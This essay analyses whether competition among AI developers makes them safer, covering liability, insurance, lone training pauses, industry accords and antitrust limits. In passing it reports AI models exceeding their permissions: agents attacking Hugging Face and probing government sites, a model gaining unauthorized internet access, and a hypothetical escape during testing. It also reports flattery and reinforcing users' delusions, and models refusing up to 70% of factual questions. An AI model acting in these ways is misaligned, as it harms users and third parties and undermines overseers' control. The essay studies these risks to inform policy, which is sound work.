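Lawsuits can push companies to make their products safer even when customers don't. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT a week after Adam Raine's parents sued it in August 2025. This suggests liability and bad publicity can change a product, but a monopolist would have faced the same lawsuit, so the case doesn't show that competition improves safety.

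### What developers copy from each other

Anthropic counts the spread of safety frameworks among the successes of its race to the top. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and some companies added filters like Anthropic's for questions about biological weapons. California, New York and the EU then wrote the idea of a framework into their rules.

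OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, but Google DeepMind took eight months, publishing in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its first one a week before the Paris summit. OpenAI may well have been responding to Anthropic, but Meta seems more likely to have been meeting the deadline. Dubach similarly points out in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could explain why the frameworks look alike. Anthropic's main contribution was probably to write the first framework, which other companies and lawmakers could adapt.

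Companies may copy weaker rules just as readily. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both added conditions about rivals within about six months after Anthropic broadened its own in October 2024. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments, although it praises Anthropic's new pledge to try to match a rival's better safeguards.

That pledge depends on cost, which is likely to limit any race to the top. Anthropic says it could afford its current protections against biological and chemical weapons on its own. But it doubts that one company alone could carry out the strongest measures in its old policy, such as security against the most capable foreign spies.

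Rivals OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. Commercial rivalry made this cooperation harder. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

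### Harms that customers don't notice

Most of these cases fit a distinction that Trout draws between accidents. One difference is whether they hurt customers or outsiders, and the other is whether they are small and frequent or rare and very large. His examples for AI include these:

| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A chatbot gives someone bad advice that does minor harm | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted work |
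| Rare and very large | A coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a major technology platform | A model escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes |

Competition gives a developer the most reason to prevent the bad advice, because customers notice it and can leave. It gives the least reason to prevent the escape, because customers may never learn how likely one was. A developer that worked for a year to make an escape less likely would have little to show them. Trout published the example in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents did something similar on a smaller scale.

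Liability should fill this gap, and for frequent harms it sometimes does. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books. But liability works badly when the harm is much larger than the company's worth. Suppose a firm is worth 100 and has a 1% chance of causing harm of 10,000. Society's expected loss is 100, but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most 1. A safeguard that costs 5 and halves the risk would save society 50 but the firm at most 0.5, so a firm that considers only money won't buy it. The same firm would pay 5 to fix a fault that was costing it 10 in lost sales.

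The largest developers are now worth so much that they could pay for many disasters. Trout tests this with a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and concludes that inability to pay isn't the main problem for the biggest firms. He considers the race for market share a bigger problem. Research into rare dangers is expensive upfront, wins few customers, and helps rivals who read the results. A start-up may also fear falling behind this year much more than a lawsuit that will probably never come.

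Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted society to prioritize safety research more. Researchers' opinions are weaker evidence than companies' spending, but the survey result is consistent with the reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Could compulsory insurance help?

Insurance could turn a rare future loss into a yearly premium. Suppose the firm worth 100 had to carry 2,000 of cover. A fair premium would be 1% of that, or 20. If the safeguard halved the risk, the premium would fall by 10, so the firm would gain by spending 5 on the safeguard. Full cover would work even better in theory, but the premium would be 100, the firm's entire worth.

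This works only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard reduces the risk. Otherwise insurance creates the same moral hazard as in banking. In the pollution studies Trout reviews, insurance sometimes made firms less careful about small, frequent incidents, but it seems to have reduced rare, severe accidents such as leaks from underground storage tanks.

Trout wants to require only the few developers at the frontier to carry insurance, and only against specific catastrophes, with at least about $2 billion of cover each. Developers couldn't use an insurance subsidiary of their own, since that would leave the risk inside the company. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make insurance companies pool the risk if the developers didn't form one.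 Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund his research.

His model is the nuclear power industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the owners of American reactors realised that one careless operator could ruin the whole industry's reputation. They set up a body to inspect each other's plants, and their mutual insurer now uses its findings to set premiums. AI developers share a reputation in much the same way. But the nuclear industry acted only after an accident, and it had a federal regulator that could take away licences. Operators already carried liability insurance before the accident, so insurance alone wasn't enough to prevent it.

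Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could judge how risky an AI company is, since they have struggled to judge companies' risk of cyberattack. Trout replies that insurers could still charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale, and refuse to cover those that lack certain protections. Charging by scale might discourage a developer from releasing a model too widely, but it wouldn't reward the developer for adding safeguards. Insurers have also missed entire categories of disaster, including the September 11 attacks and the business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic.

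The premium might also be too small to change a developer's behaviour. At 10% of the amount covered, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or about one day of OpenAI's revenue. The insurer would have to influence the developer mostly through inspections and the threat to refuse cover. That would give a private body, perhaps one owned by the developers themselves, something close to a veto over who may build frontier models. Some people fear that this would stop governments from developing their own expertise. Insurers can also save money by helping a client avoid liability rather than prevent harm, and they pay only for harms that a court would blame on the developer.

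### Harms that people enjoy

Flattery is different because customers may want more of it, as they did when OpenAI tested its flattering version of GPT-4o. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues ran experiments with about 1,600 people and found that participants rated flattering answers more highly and trusted the model more, even though the answers made them less willing to repair a quarrel. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 that August, so many users protested that it restored the old model for paying customers within days.

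Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn that companies serving consumers tend to sell advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. He thinks selling to businesses gives developers better incentives. This view is convenient for a company that sells mainly to businesses, but it has some merit. An employer loses money when a coding agent praises faulty code, while a chatbot that praises a bad decision may gain a loyal subscriber.

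More competition for consumers could therefore make flattery worse. Some people will choose a blunter chatbot if a rival offers one, but the people whom flattery harms most probably won't. Trout mentions cases in which chatbots slowly reinforced a user's delusions. Courts and insurers would also struggle with such cases, because the harm builds up over months and it is hard to prove how much of it the chatbot caused.

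## Can one developer slow down alone?

Within nine months of Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, OpenAI had paused training twice and Anthropic had delayed its next model. Both acted without waiting for a rival to agree, so these decisions are a small test of the claim that competition prevents any company from waiting.

### What stopped and what continued

A developer can slow down by delaying when it trains a model, when it lets its own staff use the model, or when it sells it. Delaying the release loses sales immediately. Delaying training reduces sales only if it makes the next product late, and delaying internal use slows research without customers noticing.

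After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored some of this work fairly quickly and reviewed the rest job by job. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success) on the latest models it meant to release. When it announced these steps on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold. It continued smaller runs, partly to gather evidence that the large one would be safe. OpenAI moved safety research to more secure systems before other paused work.

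OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It paused partly because its safety framework committed it to a halt if a model became as dangerous as Astra appeared to be. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also postponed Astra's release and told the White House that it would.

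OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, did not follow. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

On September 12 the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Eight days later OpenAI stopped again, this time because a research model had briefly gained unauthorized internet access. The pause, which OpenAI dates from September 20 to October 1 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, covered training, testing and internal use of its most capable models. OpenAI then resumed with no internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story.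 No other lab is publicly known to have stopped at the same time.

OpenAI kept selling its products throughout. In late September, with frontier training still halted, it held its developer conference and presented GPT-6.1 Sol.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails. Endorsing rules commits OpenAI to much less than a matching delay would.

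| | Training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two-week halt to some reinforcement learning; largest run held for longer | Many Astra jobs stopped until OpenAI could secure them | Astra postponed |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Reinforcement learning on the most capable models stopped | Stopped for the same models | Existing products stayed on sale |
| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of the next model delayed at least six weeks; smaller research continues | A trial 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | General release of new frontier models paused until filters against misuse improve |

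### Could they afford it?

OpenAI released Astra within five weeks of announcing that it would slow the release. By September 11, the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because so many people were using the model (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Evidently, not all of its customers had left for Claude during the delay, and OpenAI still planned to raise more money.

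The strongest form of the claim, that no company can wait at all without losing its position, is false. A leading developer can stop some of its most important work for up to two weeks, twice in three months, and remain a leading developer. But both companies chose when to pause and for how long, so they probably chose pauses that would do them little harm. OpenAI was also short of chips. A company that can't serve all its existing customers loses less by postponing a product, and may be glad to move chips from training to serving those customers.

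The pauses did have drawbacks. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figures. It is too early to judge the effects of Anthropic's delay. Nobody has tried a six-month pause, which could be long enough to close the whole gap between the leading American companies.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such pauses would depend partly on market pressure and partly on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, sees pacing as taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, and thinks a fixed delay is the wrong goal. By that measure, whether a two-week pause is long enough would depend on the fault.

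### Six weeks, or two to three days?

Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

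The figure is so low because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. During the delay, researchers can keep improving their methods and testing them on smaller models. A run that starts in January should therefore produce a better model than the same run would have in November. On the group's figures, continued research makes up for more than 90% of the six-week delay.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A customer may well wait six weeks longer for Anthropic's next model, while the date at which AI becomes capable of something dangerous hardly changes. But the same reasoning suggests that the delay hurts Anthropic less than Amodei implies, because if research makes up most of the lost time, the company also keeps most of its competitive position.

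The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic repeated it for every new model, because the repeated waits would slow the feedback loop in which models help build their successors. Lifland estimates that repeating the wait throughout takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

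Amodei wants a law that initially sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones, the first by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. That estimate is generous because it assumes the law starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All these forecasts have wide ranges around the median, so the contrast between one late run and a repeated wait is more reliable than any single number.

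### One careful lab among three

Gan's model of three racing labs gives another estimate of what one company can do. When all three put half their computing power into capability research, the assumed chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan then holds one lab at a lower share and lets the other two respond:

| Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if one lab slows | Chance if all three slow as much | Part of the full benefit that one lab achieves |
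|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

If one of three labs slows down alone, the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points. That is a meaningful reduction, though a little less than a third of what all three would achieve together under a common rule.

A lab that slows down alone loses much of its chance of winning the commercial prize. Under Gan's formula for the contest, each lab starts with a one-in-three chance. A lab that cut its research to 0.06% would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance would fall to about 1%. If it cut its research to 10%, its chance would be about 19%. A lab that cares only about profit would refuse to make either cut, and Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold.

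The rivals' response is less certain than the table suggests. When one lab slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe. But a little extra speed may also be worth more to it. If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, where N is the number of labs. With three labs the threshold is 3, the ratio Gan assumed, so a very small cut in one lab's speed leaves its rivals' speed unchanged. With a smaller prize, they would speed up. With four labs, the threshold rises to 8.

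The restraint Gan considers also lasts for the whole takeoff period, so the results are of little use for judging a two-week pause. They also leave out the revenue that sustained OpenAI during its own pause.

### What a lone pause can buy

The most obvious benefit of slowing down is time to fix faults, and a developer gains that time even if no one else stops. Suppose three labs each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster this year. If one lab halves its own risk, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 2.97% to 2.48%, even if the others change nothing. OpenAI used its pauses to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring, but it did not find every fault. Three weeks after training resumed, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in its internal systems.

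By pausing, a company can also signal to outsiders and its own staff that a danger is serious, and they have more reason to believe a company that gives something up. Several of OpenAI's senior safety people had recently left, and Freedman thinks more researchers would have followed them without the August pause. Lifland would go much further and stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious about a deal.

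Siddiqui's headline suggests less faith in OpenAI's motives, and the chip shortage is some reason for doubt. A pause that saves scarce computing power is weaker evidence of concern for safety than one that loses a company customers.

Finally, a developer can set an example. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may exaggerate their reasons because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that a company trying to lead by example has to stay near the frontier, which makes other developers move faster.

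Embedding outside evaluators is the best recent example of one company's practice spreading. Early in the autumn, Anthropic promised outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI began its own assessments with four outside groups. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic, but after the summer's incidents it had strong reasons of its own to invite outsiders.

### The Accord and the Paris Call

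Joint action would remove the careful lab's main disadvantage if it limited everyone's speed. The two agreements of autumn 2026 don't do that.

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that its controls work, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not address how fast a company may develop its models.

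Those omissions probably made the Accord easier to sign. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the heads of Meta and Nvidia, had opposed a new AI watchdog, yet both companies joined.

In Gan's model, the Accord doesn't slow the race because it doesn't change each lab's reward for speed. It could still lower the danger by increasing safety work. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. That is slightly better than the result when one lab almost stops and the others race on. But the Accord doesn't require companies to increase their safety work fivefold, and Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

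The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

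An auditor could use documents and interviews to check compliance with much of the Accord, including whether the internal team exists, whether it can overrule a project manager, and whether the board committee read the external auditor's findings. Establishing that the controls would catch a dangerous model is harder because it requires trying to defeat them. The Accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so the public may never learn which companies did badly.

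Checking whether a company has kept to the Paris Call would mean finding incidents it had not reported. There could be many of these if California is right that OpenAI disclosed only about a third of its own incidents. Finding them would require access to the company's logs and an agreed definition of a serious incident. The promise of outside testing is almost impossible to break, because each company can decide when testing is appropriate.

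A limit on speed would need the most intrusive checks. Inspectors could confirm fairly easily that a company had not begun a huge training run, because such a run occupies so many chips. But progress continues through smaller experiments, as the AI Futures Project's estimate shows, so inspectors would also have to know how the company divided its computing power between customers, safety and capability research. To enforce a 14-day wait, they would have to check whether staff were using the new model to improve the next one. Evaluators embedded in the company might be able to check these things. Without such checks, a company that secretly sped up would gain on its rivals, as it does now.

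### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that delays a model on its own has made no agreement, so it does not break this rule. Joint action can also be lawful, depending on what the companies agree to do.

Courts condemn some agreements, such as fixing prices or jointly cutting output, without weighing their benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies this test to qualifying research ventures and standards work under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act limits some of the risk of a lawsuit but doesn't exempt anyone from antitrust law. Its protection for standards work covers the body that writes the standard, not the companies that take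 part.

Developers can therefore publish safety research, warn each other about attacks, and test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A shared safety test is also easier to defend if each company remains free to meet it as early as it can and to set its own prices.

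If companies agreed not to release new models before June, they would be jointly withholding products that customers want, which looks like a cut in output. A good motive might not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The joint pause that Sam Altman discussed with his staff in September 2026 might face the same problem, depending on its terms.

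Courts have reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because competitors can use safety as an excuse. In 1969 the US government accused the large American carmakers of delaying pollution controls through an agreement to develop them together. The companies settled the case.

A joint limit on research, with no agreement about products or prices, falls somewhere in between. Gan thinks the law should distinguish such limits from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. He also cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the regular meetings under the Accord may raise concerns. The president's signature doesn't exempt the companies, but Congress could exempt them or impose the limit itself. Companies may generally lobby together for a legal limit even if agreeing to it privately would be illegal.

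### If foreign rivals keep going

American law can't make a Chinese developer wait. If American companies stopped for long enough, a Chinese company would take the lead, and the US would give up both the technology and its influence over how others build it. President Trump made this argument during OpenAI's September pause. Soon after agreeing with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, he said the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

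The objection is much stronger against a long stop than a short one. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if researchers made up none of the lost time, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Anthropic is also using part of the delay to protect its model weights. If a foreign government stole them, the company's lead over that country could disappear immediately, so a pause to improve security may preserve more of the lead than it loses. American releases also help followers catch up, so a later release may delay some of China's progress too.

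Amodei accepts the core of the objection. He opposes stopping AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful systems first. He wants the US to keep its controls on chip exports while it works with China on safety. Lifland agrees that a slowdown in one country has limits, but he thinks very low risk probably requires a deal with China, because learning to build superhuman AI safely will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would resume development only if China refused, and then as slowly as the US could without losing.

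They disagree mostly about how much time safety needs. If another year of careful work is enough, the US might be able to delay that long alone, but if the work takes ten years, no American company or law can create that long a delay without other countries.

### Who gains, and what users lose

A joint slowdown could benefit the companies that are ahead. It would preserve their ranking, spare them some of the cost of the next model, and let them sell the current one for longer. Mandatory audits would also burden a small developer more than they would Anthropic. These are good reasons to have someone other than the leading companies write the rules.

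Some of Amodei's proposals are inconvenient for Anthropic, however. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. A company seeking only protection would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. Exempting smaller developers with models well behind the frontier would answer part of the objection, though a speed limit would still make it harder for them to know when they had caught up.

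Delay also hurts users. People would wait longer for better medical research or help with their work, and companies that defend computer networks would wait longer for a model that finds flaws before attackers do. If a new model would be worth $1 billion a month to its users, a six-week delay would cost them about $1.4 billion. To justify that loss, the delay would have to make a $1 trillion disaster at least 0.14 percentage points less likely. That is plausible if the developer uses the time to repair a serious fault, but not if it only waits. A developer can reduce the harm from delay by giving a new model to trusted defenders first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.
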